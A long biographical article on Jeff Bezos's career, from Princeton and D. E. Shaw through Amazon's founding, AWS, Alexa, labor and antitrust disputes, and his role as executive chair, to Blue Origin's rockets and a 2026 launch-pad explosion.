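# Jeff Bezos: a professional biography from Princeton and D. E. Shaw to Amazon, Blue Origin and AI

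## From Princeton to the founding of Amazon, 1982 to 1995

Jeffrey Preston Bezos (born January 12, 1964) is an American businessman who founded the online retailer Amazon in 1994 and ran it until 2021. As of December 2026, he is Amazon's executive chair, heading the board and keeping a working role in the company. He also founded the rocket company Blue Origin, owns The Washington Post, and is co-chief executive of Prometheus, an AI company that builds tools for designing and manufacturing physical products. He originally planned to become a physicist, then spent eight years in finance before founding Amazon.

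### Princeton

Bezos entered Princeton University in 1982 to study theoretical physics and took computer science classes mostly because he enjoyed them. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Jeff Bezos* episode, he traced his switch away from physics to one night's homework. He and a friend had spent three hours on a partial differential equation (an equation for something that varies in several dimensions at once, such as heat spreading through a metal plate) without making progress. They took it to a classmate from Sri Lanka, Yasantha Rajakarunanayake, who stared at it for perhaps ten seconds and correctly answered "Cosine." He then wrote out three pages of equations to show them why, and everything cancelled. He told them he hadn't done all that in his head, but had solved a similar problem a few years earlier and could see how the new one mapped onto it.

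Bezos concluded that he would make a mediocre theoretical physicist, in a field that he thought only a very few exceptional minds push forward. But he was comparing himself with the best students around him. Princeton University's *Amazon's Bezos selected as Baccalaureate speaker* (2009) confirms that he graduated in 1986 with highest honors in electrical engineering and computer science and was a member of Phi Beta Kappa, the academic honor society. The cosine story is his own recollection, which was decades old by the time he told it in public.

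At Princeton, Bezos was also president of the campus chapter of Students for the Exploration and Development of Space, a student society that promotes spaceflight. He first encountered the internet in a Princeton astrophysics class in 1985. According to the journalist Brad Stone's *The Everything Store* (2013), the main independent history of Amazon's early years, he did not think about the internet's commercial uses until much later.

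### Fitel, Bankers Trust and D. E. Shaw

Bezos had offers from Intel, Bell Labs and Andersen Consulting, but chose Fitel, a start-up owned by two Columbia University professors who were building a private computer network across the Atlantic for stock traders. One of them, Graciela Chichilnisky, told Stone that Bezos ran the firm's operations in London and in Tokyo at different times. Accounts of his title differ. The journalist David Sheff calls him associate director of technology and development, while others say he was head of development and director of customer service.

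The dates from 1988 onward are firmer because they appear in Amazon's *Amendment No. 5 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (1997), the prospectus the company filed with US regulators before first selling shares to the public. Bezos worked at Bankers Trust, a New York bank, from April 1988 to December 1990 and became a vice president in February 1990, at 26. He was already trying to leave, and in his spare time in 1989 and 1990 he worked on a business that would send customers a personalized newsletter by fax. His partner was Halsey Minor, a young employee of the brokerage Merrill Lynch who later started the news site CNET. The business collapsed when Merrill Lynch withdrew the money it had promised. Bezos therefore wanted to start a company, and was even interested in selling information over a network, some years before the web.

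Bezos was ready to leave Wall Street when a headhunter persuaded him to meet one more firm, D. E. Shaw & Co. He joined in December 1990, became a senior vice president in 1992 and stayed until June 1994.

D. E. Shaw was an early quantitative hedge fund. A hedge fund is a private pool of money, mostly from wealthy people and institutions, whose managers may trade in nearly anything. In a quantitative fund, mathematical models running on computers pick the trades. The simplest trades exploit a price gap. If a share costs $50.00 in New York and the equivalent of $50.10 in London, a program can buy it in New York, sell it in London and keep ten cents a share, less costs. Other traders soon close the gap, so the profit depends on trading fast and often. Most of the patterns such firms look for are subtler and may be due to chance, so the firms need statisticians. At D. E. Shaw, any of the computer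 scientists could propose a trading idea, but it had to pass statistical tests before the firm put money on it.

The founder, David Shaw, had a doctorate in computer science from Stanford and taught the subject at Columbia until the investment bank Morgan Stanley hired him in 1986 to work on automated trading. Two years later he left to start D. E. Shaw in Manhattan with $28 million from the investor Donald Sussman. He preferred to recruit scientists and mathematicians over financiers. Bezos greatly admired Shaw and kept using some of his methods after leaving the firm. Everyone who interviewed a candidate at D. E. Shaw chose one of four verdicts, from "strong no hire" to "strong hire", and a single objection could rule the candidate out. Amazon employees still voted in the same four categories when Stone wrote his book.

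By 1993 Bezos was managing D. E. Shaw's options trading group in Chicago from New York, though he does not seem to have invented trading models himself. He then managed the firm's entry into the "third market", where small investors could trade shares away from the New York Stock Exchange and avoid its usual commissions. Bernard Madoff, whose vast fraud came to light in 2008, led that business, and Bezos's division struggled to catch up with him.

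Bezos's last and most important assignment there was to find out what the company could do with the internet. Shaw, who gave him the job, regarded the company as a technology laboratory that happened to have begun with investing. The two met for a few hours each week to think up ideas, and Bezos then checked whether they could work. One was free email paid for by advertising, which the firm turned into a company called Juno. Another was online share trading, which became a subsidiary that Shaw later sold to Merrill Lynch. They called a third idea "the everything store", an internet company that would stand between manufacturers and customers, sell nearly every kind of product all over the world, and let buyers post written reviews.

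### The decision to leave

Bezos usually begins the story of Amazon's founding with a statistic about the web's growth. In *2010 Baccalaureate Remarks*, Bezos (2010) told Princeton's graduating class that he had come across the fact that web usage was growing at 2,300 percent a year. At that rate, whatever the figure measured would be 24 times as large after twelve months. He described his reaction to Taylor (1996) in *Who's Writing the Book on Web Business?*, a Fast Company interview: "anything growing that fast is going to be ubiquitous very quickly."

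The 2,300 percent figure was probably a mistake. Open Book Systems, a digital publishing firm that had worked with the internet researcher John Quarterman, traces it to Quarterman's newsletter, which reported that the bytes sent over the web had risen by a factor of 2,057 between January 1993 and January 1994. Bezos apparently calculated from this that web activity had grown by a factor of about 2,300 in a full year, and at some point "times" became "percent". If that is right, the figure in all his speeches is too low by a factor of nearly a hundred. The difference matters little to his argument, which depended only on the web being tiny and growing extremely fast. Even with the correct figure, he would not have known how many more people were online, because bytes measure traffic, and one picture uses far more of them than a page of text.

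Bezos then listed 20 categories of product that he might sell online, including music, magazines, and computer hardware and software. Fortune (1996) reported that he narrowed the list to books and music, then preferred books because there were more of them (about 1.3 million in print, against 300,000 music titles) and because the largest publishers looked less imposing than the largest music companies. Other counts put the number of books at 1.5 million in English and 3 million in all languages. The largest physical bookstores held about 175,000 titles, and a printed catalogue of the full range was impractical, since Bezos reckoned that even the 1.1 million titles Amazon offered in 1996 would fill seven New York City phone books. The large selection was the main argument for books, because Bezos believed that customers would put up with the slow, awkward web of the mid-1990s only for something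 they could get no other way, such as a shop with a million titles.

Books also had practical advantages. Every copy of a title is identical, so a buyer knows what will arrive, and two distributors, Ingram and Baker & Taylor, handled most of the trade, so a newcomer did not have to approach thousands of publishers (Farnam Street, 2013, summarizing Stone's book). Bezos flew to Los Angeles for the American booksellers' convention and found that the big wholesalers already kept their stock lists in electronic form, according to Academy of Achievement's *Jeffrey P. Bezos*, a profile with a long interview from 2001. Much of the catalogue for an online shop therefore already existed. The shop could also wait for a customer's order before getting the book from a wholesaler, which kept very little money tied up in stock.

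He then told Shaw that he wanted to leave and sell books on the internet. Shaw took him for a two-hour walk in Central Park. By Bezos's account, Shaw said it was a good idea but would be a better one for somebody who didn't already have a good job, and persuaded him to think for 48 hours before deciding. Leaving mid-year meant giving up his annual bonus.

Bezos says he settled the matter with what he calls a "regret minimization framework". He imagined himself at 80 and asked which choice he would regret. He was sure he would not regret trying and failing, but he thought that never having tried would haunt him every day. He said in the Academy of Achievement interview that this made the decision "incredibly easy", but nine years later he told the Princeton graduates that it had been a difficult choice. The method has an obvious bias, since it gives almost no weight to the short-term consequences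 of failure. Those consequences were fairly minor for a 30-year-old with savings, a Princeton degree and a Wall Street record, so the bias did him little harm.

The prospectus confirms that Bezos left D. E. Shaw in June 1994 and founded the company in July, and the list of 20 products was in print by 1996. But the account of what was said in Central Park comes from Bezos, as his reasoning about old age must, and neither appears in Taylor's interview, the earliest of these accounts. The accounts also differ on timing. In Taylor's version, Bezos noticed the growth figure in the summer of 1994, quit, and only then analyzed what to sell. The prospectus dates leave hardly any room for that, and the spring of 1994, which Bezos gave in 2001, fits much better.

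If so, he did the research while Shaw was still paying him to look for internet businesses, which is also how Stone describes it. Bezos left this out of his Princeton address, where he said he had the idea while working at "a financial firm" and took it to his boss. He also didn't mention that his boss had been discussing online shops with him for months. He was more open in 2001, when he said he and Shaw had already talked about the subject in a general way. Shaw had confirmed the store idea to The New York Times Magazine in 1999. But the decision to start with books and stake his career on them does look like Bezos's own.

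### Cadabra, the garage and the first money

Bezos chose Seattle because he wanted to be near plenty of programmers and a large book warehouse, which he found in Roseburg, Oregon. He also wanted a state with a small population, because a mail-order company had to charge sales tax to customers in any state where it had a business presence. A base in California or New York would have meant charging many customers the tax. He told Taylor that he had even looked into setting up on an Indian reservation near San Francisco to avoid this.

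His wife, MacKenzie (now MacKenzie Scott), was a fellow Princeton graduate who had worked for him at D. E. Shaw, and she backed the plan from the start. Over the Independence Day weekend of 1994 the two flew to Texas, picked up a 1988 Chevrolet Blazer that his father had given them, and set off for Seattle. She drove while he typed the first draft of a roughly 30-page business plan. In the company's early days she kept the books, handled its financial administration and negotiated some of its freight deals.

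A friend's divorce lawyer incorporated the company. When he asked over a cell phone what to call it, Bezos said "Cadabra", as in abracadabra, and the lawyer heard "cadaver". Bezos registered the name anyway and by his own account dropped it about three months later. He renamed the company Amazon after the world's largest river. The new name also started with A, which was an advantage because many web listings were then alphabetical.

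Bezos started the business in the garage of a rented two-bedroom house in Bellevue, across the lake from Seattle. Extension cords ran from the house, and the computers sat on tables he had made from doors. On the way north he had stopped in San Francisco to interview engineers and found Shel Kaphan, who joined in October 1994 and designed the systems that ran the shop. Bezos later called Kaphan the most important person in the company's history.

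The share sales and loans disclosed in Amazon's prospectus suggest that Bezos's own money came first, although he has said that the first capital came mainly from his parents. In July 1994 he bought 10.2 million shares for $10,000, and by November he had lent the company another $44,000 without interest. Amazon lost $52,000 before the end of the year, so it ran more or less on his $54,000 for its first seven months. He also personally guaranteed the company's credit cards.

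Bezos's parents put a large part of their life savings into Amazon in 1995. His father, Miguel, whose first question had been what the internet was, bought 582,528 shares in February at $0.1717 each, for about $100,000. In July a family trust that Bezos's mother, Jacklyn, controlled bought 847,716 more at the same price, for about $145,600. The total, roughly $245,600, is somewhat less than the $300,000 given in most accounts, including the Academy of Achievement's.

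Bezos told them there was a 70 percent chance that they would lose their whole investment, and he is said to have given other early investors the same warning. He considered this optimistic, because he put a start-up's normal odds of success at about 10 percent and his own at 30. The figure was a judgment, and he has not described any calculation behind it. He also found it a relief, because someone who expects to fail has less reason to be anxious and can work on removing the biggest risks one at a time.

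Amazon raised a second round later in 1995. Venture capital firms weren't interested, so Bezos approached about 60 individuals and persuaded around 20 of them to invest some $50,000 each, for a total of $1 million. The prospectus figures are fairly consistent with his account. Tom Alberg, an Amazon director, paid almost exactly $50,000 for 150,000 shares that December, at nearly twice the price Bezos's parents had paid. The company took in $1.2 million from financing over the year, about the combined total for his parents and the 20 investors.

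After a trial with 300 friends and acquaintances, the site opened to the public on July 16, 1995. Within 30 days, orders had come from all 50 states and 45 other countries, and the staff of about ten were completely unprepared for them. They did their regular jobs by day and packed books until the early morning, on their hands and knees on a concrete floor. Bezos remembers saying that they needed knee pads, and a colleague suggesting tables instead. By September the company was selling $20,000 worth of books a week, and it ended the year with net sales of $511,000 and a loss of $303,000.

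## Amazon as chief executive and executive chair

### The 1997 letter

Amazon sold shares to the public for the first time on May 15, 1997, at $18 each. Bezos's first annual letter to shareholders came out the following spring and began with the company's growth. Amazon had served more than 1.5 million customers by the end of 1997, and sales had risen 838 percent that year to $147.8 million, according to the text in O'Reilly's *It's All About the Long Term*. Amazon had also lost about $30 million, and much of the letter explained why Bezos would not rush to make a profit.

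Bezos's argument starts from the theory that a share is worth its portion of all the cash the business will ever produce for its owners, with later cash counting for less. If an investor could earn 10 percent a year elsewhere, $100 due in one year is worth about $91 today, and $100 due in ten years about $39. Even so, most of a young company's value lies in distant years, when Bezos expected the market leader to do best. In a passage that the software firm Visible quotes, he wrote that leadership would bring more revenue, higher profitability and a better return on invested capital. If he had to choose, he would put the present value of future cash ahead of good-looking accounts.

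In his 2004 letter, Bezos used an invented example to show how much profit and cash can differ. A machine for transporting people costs $160 million, lasts four years and earns $100 million a year in fares. Running it costs $50 million a year, and accountants spread its price over its life at $40 million a year, which leaves an annual profit of $10 million. If the owner keeps buying machines so that profit doubles every year, the business will have used up $530 million more than it has brought in after four years, because the owner pays for each machine up front.

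Amazon's retail business, by contrast, collected money from customers at once and paid suppliers weeks later, so growth produced cash before it produced profit. As late as 2014, Amazon lost $241 million on sales of $89 billion but generated almost $2 billion in cash after investments.

Bezos often attached the 1997 letter to later ones, as Quartz noted when he announced that he was stepping down. Amazon's *Corporate governance* page still repeats the letter's principles.

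### The dot-com crash

The letter's long-term approach could work only if the company survived long enough to benefit. After Amazon went public, Bezos built warehouses, added toys and electronics, and bought stakes in other start-ups, including the pet-supply shop Pets.com, which closed in 2000. Amazon lost $720 million in 1999 and $1.4 billion in 2000. It borrowed about $2 billion to pay for the expansion and cover its losses, mostly by selling convertible bonds, which lenders can exchange for shares at a set price.

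In June 2000 Ravi Suria, a bond analyst at Lehman Brothers, warned that Amazon could run out of money within a year. Paying suppliers late helps only while sales are growing, because each month's customers cover the previous month's bills. If growth slowed, or if nervous suppliers asked for payment sooner, Amazon's cash would run down. Amazon rejected his analysis, but its share price fell by more than 90 percent between late 1999 and the autumn of 2001.

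Amazon is often said to have had only $350 million in cash at its low point. The company ended 2000 with $1.1 billion in cash and securities it could easily sell, so the lower figure must refer to another date or exclude the securities. Much of the $1.1 billion came from a bond sale in Europe in February 2000, about a month before the stock market peaked, and investors might well have refused to buy the bonds a few months later.

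Bezos then cut costs. In January 2001 Amazon laid off 1,300 people, about 15 percent of its staff, and closed a warehouse in Georgia and a call center in Seattle. It made its first quarterly profit, $5 million, at the end of that year and its first annual profit in 2003, when it earned $35 million on sales of $5.3 billion. The business could pay its way, but Amazon probably reached that point only because it had borrowed just in time.

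During the crisis, in November 2000, Bezos also let outside sellers offer goods on Amazon's product pages, in direct competition with Amazon. Amazon took a commission on each of their sales without buying the stock. In his 2016 letter, Bezos recalled that many smart colleagues had disagreed with the decision and that it led to hundreds of smaller disputes. Outside sellers' share of the goods sold on Amazon rose from 3 percent in 1999 to 58 percent in 2018.

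### Amazon Web Services

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has two starting dates because Amazon used the name for two different things. In July 2002 it launched a free service that let outside programmers copy product information from its catalogue into their own websites. The business that rents storage and computing power to other organizations began in 2006, with storage (S3) in March at 15 cents per gigabyte a month and computers (EC2) in August at 10 cents an hour.

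Before EC2, a start-up had to buy servers, find somewhere to put them and guess how many it would need. An EC2 customer could rent a computer over the internet within minutes. Amazon's software divided each physical server into several "virtual machines", which behaved like separate computers. A firm that needed 100 machines for ten hours paid $100 and then gave them back. Because customers are busy at different times, Amazon could serve them all with fewer machines than they would have needed separately.

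Amazon Web Services (AWS) came mainly out of the company's own software problems. By 2010 Amazon's shop consisted of hundreds of small programs that communicated through fixed interfaces, and a single product page used 200 to 300 of them. Bezos described this system in his 2010 shareholder letter, which Amazon's technology chief, Werner Vogels, reprinted on his blog, All Things Distributed, as *The Amazon.com 2010 Shareholder Letter Focusses on Technology* (2011). The basic design of AWS's storage products came from tools that Amazon's engineers had built for the shop. A popular story says that AWS began as a way to rent out computers that Amazon needed only at Christmas, but that could not have worked for long, because Amazon would have had to throw its customers off every December.

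Andy Jassy, who had joined Amazon in 1997, founded and led AWS with Bezos's backing. By Stone's account, the EC2 team proposed charging 15 cents an hour, which would have roughly broken even, and Bezos lowered it to 10. When a team member warned him that Amazon could lose money that way for a long time, he answered, "Great." He thought high margins would attract competitors.

AWS revenue grew from $4.6 billion in 2014 to $108 billion in 2024, according to *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy's 2024 Letter to Shareholders* (Jassy and Quinn, 2025), a copy of the letter with a cloud-cost consultant's comments. AWS accounted for only 17 percent of Amazon's sales in 2024 but more than half of its operating profit. Its revenue reached $129 billion in 2025, according to *Bezos names Amazon chip arm as company's next pillar* (Young, 2026).

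AWS is the best evidence for the 1997 letter's approach. But in his last letter as chief executive, which Amazon published in April 2021, Bezos wrote that neither AWS nor Alexa had even been an idea in 1997.

### Machine learning, from recommendations to Alexa

Amazon's first well-known use of machine learning (software that learns patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules) was recommending products. Looking for customers with similar tastes was too slow with millions of shoppers, so Amazon's engineers compared products instead. Suppose 100 people bought one book, 400 bought another, and 60 bought both. One standard measure of similarity divides 60 by 200, the square root of 100 × 400, to give a score of 0.3. A score of 1 would mean that exactly the same people bought both. Amazon could calculate these scores in advance, then look up the closest matches whenever a customer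 bought something.

By the time of the 2010 letter, Amazon also used machine learning to forecast demand, detect fraud and rank search results. Bezos wrote that hand-written rules could do such jobs but tended to break as conditions changed. For search, Amazon used "random forests", which combine the answers of many decision trees. Each tree sorts products through a series of questions about their attributes and is trained on a different random sample of the data. Bezos told shareholders that these techniques "lead directly to free cash flow", but he gave no figures for how much cash they produced.

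Alexa, the voice assistant in Amazon's Echo speakers, was more clearly Bezos's own project. Stone reports that in January 2011 Bezos emailed colleagues proposing a $20 device controlled entirely by voice, with its "brains in the cloud". Amazon started work on the Echo at about the same time as its Fire phone. The phone failed and cost the company a $170 million write-down in 2014, but Bezos wrote in his 2018 letter, reprinted by Business Insider, that the phone's developers and their experience had sped up work on the Echo. He said the computer in Star Trek was the inspiration.

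The Echo speaker went on sale in November 2014. When a user says "Alexa, set a timer for ten minutes", the speaker detects the wake word "Alexa" and sends the recording to AWS. Software there turns the sound into text, picks the matching command from a list and fills in the detail "ten minutes". This works well for timers and music but badly for requests that nobody anticipated. Customers had bought more than 100 million Alexa devices by early 2019, but they did little shopping through them. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the devices business had lost more than $25 billion from 2017 to 2021.

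Bezos made his most general case for AI in his 2016 letter, *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?* He used "Day 2" to mean the stagnation that ends in a company's death, and argued that one defense against it was to adopt powerful outside trends quickly. He considered machine learning an obvious one. Programmers had long automated tasks that they could describe with exact rules, and machine learning now let them automate many tasks that they could not describe that way. He mentioned Alexa, delivery drones and the checkout-free Amazon Go shops, but expected much of the benefit to come from less visible improvements to forecasting, search and fraud detection.

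That prediction has held up better than some of his examples. Amazon decided in January 2026 to close the Go shops. It also struggled at first to sell machine learning to AWS customers, and Bezos admitted in the 2018 letter that early attempts to offer its internal tools had failed.

Bezos did not anticipate large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and power today's chatbots, in any of these letters. ChatGPT appeared 16 months after he stepped down as chief executive, and Amazon did not release Alexa+, a version of Alexa rebuilt around such models, until 2025. He and Jassy probably share responsibility for the delay, since Amazon had a large speech and language team for years under both of them.

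### Pay, face recognition and antitrust

Amazon's median employee earned $28,446 in 2017, counting part-time staff and workers outside the United States. In September 2018 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Stop BEZOS Act, a bill to tax large employers for the public benefits their workers received. A month later Amazon announced a minimum of $15 an hour for all its US employees, about twice the federal minimum wage. "We listened to our critics," Bezos said. The increase covered more than 250,000 employees and 100,000 seasonal workers.

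When Amazon raised its minimum wage to $15 an hour, it also ended stock awards and monthly bonuses for hourly workers. Some long-serving employees complained that they would lose money, but the company replied that the higher wage more than made up for the change. Average pay in its US warehouses and delivery network is now more than $23 an hour, according to Amazon's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders & Proxy Statement* (2026), though an average is not directly comparable with the earlier $15 minimum.

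Critics also complained about working conditions. After The New York Times described Amazon's office culture as punishing, Bezos defended it in a 2016 letter to shareholders, as Fortune's *Amazon's Bezos Defends Corporate Culture In Letter to Shareholders* (2016) reported. In April 2021, warehouse workers in Bessemer, Alabama, voted against forming a union. Bezos wrote that he took no comfort in the result and that Amazon needed to do better for its employees, though he rejected the claim that it treated them like robots. Amazon now reports that its rate of recorded injuries has fallen 43 percent in six years, but that figure doesn't compare Amazon with other employers.

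Rekognition, an AWS service that analyzes images and can match faces, led to a dispute over police surveillance. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to compare every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, and it wrongly matched 28 of them. People of color made up about 20 percent of Congress but nearly 40 percent of the false matches. Amazon objected that the ACLU had accepted matches with confidence scores as low as 80 percent, when police should require 99 percent. But 80 percent was the service's default setting, and police departments could leave it unchanged.

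Bezos said in 2019 that face recognition had good uses but could be abused, and that Amazon was drafting rules to propose to lawmakers. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, Amazon barred police from using its face recognition service for a year, and in 2021 it extended the ban indefinitely.

The largest legal case concerns the marketplace that Bezos opened in 2000. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, sued Amazon in September 2023 and is now joined by 18 states and Puerto Rico. According to *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026), the plaintiffs argue that Amazon's pricing rules cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year.

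When several sellers offer the same product, Amazon puts one offer behind the main purchase button, in what it calls the Buy Box. The FTC says that since 2015 Amazon has disqualified a seller's offer from the Buy Box if it finds the product cheaper elsewhere. A seller might charge $30 for a toaster on Amazon, to cover Amazon's fees, and $27 on its own site. To get back into the Buy Box, it can lower its Amazon price or raise the price on its own site, and the effect on prices overall depends largely on which one sellers choose. The FTC argues that such rules push prices up across the internet. Amazon replies that it should not promote a bad deal and that the rules protect customers' trust.

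The FTC's complaint also alleges that Bezos personally told executives to accept more irrelevant advertisements in search results because they brought in so much money. Amazon denies breaking the law. Judge John Chun is due to hear the case in Seattle without a jury from March 29, 2027, and both sides responded to the last big pretrial requests on November 25, 2026. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that the trial date could move because a related California trial may start late. In a separate suit, the FTC and 22 states accuse Amazon of secretly overcharging advertisers by more than $20 billion, according to Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*.

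### The handover to Andy Jassy

Bezos stepped down as chief executive on July 5, 2021, having announced the change that February. Fortune's *What is Amazon without Jeff Bezos?* (2021) noted that the date was exactly 27 years after he founded the company. Jassy, the head of Amazon's most profitable business, succeeded him. In Bezos's last full year as chief executive, Amazon had sales of $386 billion and about 1.3 million employees.

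Jassy runs the company's operations. As executive chair, Bezos heads the board and guides the senior managers. Jamie Gorelick, the lead independent director, approves the board's agendas with management and chairs the sessions that only independent directors attend. Amazon pays Bezos a salary of about $80,000 and spends $1.6 million on his travel and security, according to Fortune's *Andy Jassy* page.

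Bezos held 950,434,581 Amazon shares, or 8.8 percent of the company, on February 24, 2026. He can vote 68 million of these but cannot sell them. The Star-Telegram's *Who owns Amazon?* valued the stake at $255 billion in mid-May. Years of share sales have helped pay for Blue Origin's rockets. He is still the largest shareholder but does not control the company, because each share carries one vote.

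In 2026, the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, proposed that Amazon's chair be somewho had never been an executive of the company, which would have removed Bezos from the post. It argued that Prometheus, the AI company Bezos co-leads, could become Amazon's competitor or business partner. The board opposed the proposal, saying that Bezos's large stake aligned his interests with those of other long-term shareholders and that a committee of independent directors already reviewed conflicts of interest. But in the same document as the board's reply, Amazon discloses that it has no written policy for reviewing deals with its directors' other companies and relies on the committee's judgment.

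### Work on AI since 2021

Bezos has said that nearly all his work at Amazon is now on AI, but it is hard to trace particular decisions to him. The clearest evidence of his views is a July interview with Fortune (2026), in which he said that Amazon's chip business was "lining up to be our next pillar", alongside Marketplace, the Prime membership program and AWS. GeekWire called this one of his clearest public endorsements of Amazon's effort to design AI chips.

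Amazon's custom chip business began while Bezos was chief executive, when the company bought the Israeli chip designer Annapurna Labs in 2015. Amazon's Trainium chips train and run AI models and reduce its dependence on Nvidia, the dominant supplier. Young reported that by April 2026 Amazon's custom chips were generating revenue at a rate of more than $20 billion a year. Amazon had installed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips and sold all their capacity.

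These chips are part of a very expensive bet. Amazon's capital spending was $131 billion in 2025, and its forecast for 2026, mostly for AWS and AI, rose from about $200 billion in July to about $220 billion by October. Jassy has defended the spending by citing existing customer commitments, whereas Bezos talked about invention and the long term, much as he did in 1997. In 2025 an analyst described Amazon as "in last place in AI", and Bezos, as the largest shareholder, has an obvious interest in persuading investors otherwise.

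Amazon has also invested in AI companies, most importantly Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It invested $8 billion in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024, and Anthropic rents computing power from AWS and uses Trainium chips. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, Amazon and Google together kept nearly 30 percent of it and made a paper gain of roughly $260 billion, according to Fortune. Jassy spoke for Amazon when it announced the first investment. Bezos, as chair, would normally take part in a board discussion of a commitment that large, but his role in the decision is unclear.

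## Blue Origin and The Washington Post

Bezos owns The Washington Post outright, and Blue Origin took no money from outside investors until December 2026. He could keep either one going for as long as he was willing to pay, whereas at Amazon, which he does not control, he had to explain losses to other shareholders every year. He has been much more patient with Blue Origin than with the Post.

### Moving industry off Earth

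Bezos first described his plans for space in 1982, in his graduation speech at Miami Palmetto Senior High School. The Miami Herald reported at the time that he wanted to build hotels, amusement parks and colonies in orbit for two or three million people, so that the Earth could be preserved as a kind of park. At Princeton he came across the work of the physicist Gerard O'Neill, who taught there and had proposed huge rotating habitats made from material mined on the Moon. Bezos now talks more about moving heavy industry off Earth than about moving people, but his purpose is still to preserve the Earth, which he called "the garden planet" in an interview with CNBC (2026) at his Florida rocket factory.

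His main argument, which he set out in a 2019 presentation, concerns energy. World energy use has historically grown by about 3 percent a year. At that rate, it would be about 370 times as large in 200 years, and Bezos calculated that supplying it would mean covering the Earth's entire surface in solar cells. The arithmetic is roughly right, but the result depends heavily on the growth rate. Over the past decade, energy use has grown by about 1.5 percent a year, which would make it only about 20 times as large after 200 years. The argument is therefore a reason to start early on work that may take centuries, but it does not set a deadline.

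### A company without deadlines

Bezos founded Blue Origin in September 2000, during the worst of Amazon's share-price collapse. It began as a small research group near Seattle that included the science fiction writer Neal Stephenson. The group spent its first few years looking for a better way to reach space than chemical rockets, but didn't find one. The company's motto, *Gradatim Ferociter*, means "step by step, ferociously".

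In 2017 Bezos said he was selling about $1 billion of Amazon shares a year to pay for Blue Origin, and in 2026 he told CNBC that he was still funding the company that way. By then Blue Origin had 14,000 employees.

All this money may have slowed the company down. Elon Musk founded SpaceX a year and a half after Blue Origin and reached orbit in 2008, while Blue Origin took until 2025. SpaceX nearly went bankrupt in its early years and badly needed paying customers, but Blue Origin could keep developing engines with hardly any. *Bezos' Blue Origin is raising outside capital for the first time* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that the US government had paid SpaceX about $15.7 billion for contract work since 2008 and Blue Origin $2.9 billion.

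Bezos accepted the criticism, at least in part. He said in 2023 that Blue Origin needed to be much faster and that this was one reason he had given up running Amazon. At the end of that year he brought in Dave Limp, who had run Amazon's Alexa devices business, as chief executive.

### New Shepard

Blue Origin's first working rocket, New Shepard, carries a capsule straight up to just over 100 kilometers, a common definition of the edge of space. The capsule separates and coasts, letting its passengers float for a few minutes before it descends under parachutes. The booster uses its engine to land upright so that it can fly again. It first landed this way after a trip to space in November 2015, a month before SpaceX landed the booster of an orbital rocket.

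SpaceX's landing was much harder. New Shepard reaches about one kilometer per second, but a spacecraft needs nearly eight to stay in orbit. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so each kilogram in orbit has around 60 times as much as a kilogram on New Shepard.

On July 20, 2021, 15 days after he stepped down as Amazon's chief executive, Bezos flew on New Shepard's first crewed flight. He was joined by his brother Mark, the 82-year-old pilot Wally Funk and an 18-year-old student, Oliver Daemen. The trip lasted about ten minutes. Afterward he thanked Amazon's employees and customers, saying, "you guys paid for all of this." The remark accurately described how Blue Origin was funded, but many people found it tactless because it came three months after the union vote in Alabama.

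Blue Origin sold further flights to tourists and researchers until January 2026, when it paused them for at least two years. The research firm Sacra links the pause to the demands of the company's Moon lander.

### New Glenn and the Moon lander

Bezos's larger plans depend on the New Glenn rocket. According to *Blue Origin*, the Luxembourg Space Agency's profile of the company, the current version can lift 45 metric tons to low Earth orbit. It has seven engines on its first stage and two on its second, so recovering the first stage saves most of the engines. Blue Origin is also developing a larger version with nine engines on the first stage and four on the second.

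Blue Origin announced the New Glenn rocket in 2016 and hoped to fly it by 2020. It first flew in January 2025 and reached orbit, but Blue Origin lost the first stage during its descent. On the second flight, on November 13, 2025, New Glenn launched two small NASA spacecraft toward Mars, and its first stage landed on Jacklyn, a ship in the Atlantic named after Bezos's mother. Only SpaceX had previously landed the first stage of a rocket that had sent a payload into orbit or beyond.

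NASA's largest contract with Blue Origin is for a lander to take astronauts to the Moon's surface. The company lost the first competition in April 2021, when NASA chose SpaceX alone, for $2.9 billion. Bezos then offered to cover up to $2 billion of the government's costs if NASA hired Blue Origin as well. Blue Origin also filed a formal protest and then sued, without success. In May 2023 NASA awarded Blue Origin a separate $3.4 billion contract, arguing that a second supplier would increase competition and save taxpayers money.

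Under the fixed-price contract, NASA pays set amounts as Blue Origin reaches agreed milestones, and the company must cover any overrun. When it won the contract, Blue Origin said it would put in more than $3.4 billion of its own money, which in practice meant Bezos's. Few companies could have made such an offer, and it is probably the clearest case of Blue Origin using his wealth to win work it might otherwise have lost.

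### The explosion of May 2026

New Glenn flew for a third time on April 19, 2026. On May 28, Blue Origin was preparing the next rocket for a "hot-fire" test, in which the engines run while the rocket stays bolted to the launch pad. As the seven engines ignited, a fire broke out at the base, and moments later the rocket exploded. Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin vows to resume New Glenn flights by year's end* (2026) describes a fireball visible across the Florida peninsula. The explosion destroyed the machine that carried the rocket to the pad and raised it upright, and knocked down a lightning tower. The launch site's fuel and oxygen tanks, which take a long time to replace, survived. The Amazon satellites due to fly on the rocket were not aboard.

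Blue Origin had no other launch pad for New Glenn, while SpaceX had two pads in Florida and one in California. NASA was counting on New Glenn to launch a lander in 2027 for docking tests with astronauts in Earth orbit, ahead of a Moon landing planned for 2028. Two days before the explosion, NASA had also announced contracts for Blue Origin to deliver rovers and experiments to the Moon.

In August Limp said the failure had started at the main oxygen valve on one of the BE-4 engines, and that inspections of the recovered hardware had confirmed this. He said the company could fix the problem with small changes to the valve, which could be fitted to existing engines. This is Blue Origin's own finding, and Limp said engineers were still working through the other possible causes (Phelan, 2026, *We May Finally Know Why New Glenn Exploded on the Launch Pad*). The fault also matters to United Launch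 Alliance, a competitor whose Vulcan rocket uses two BE-4s.

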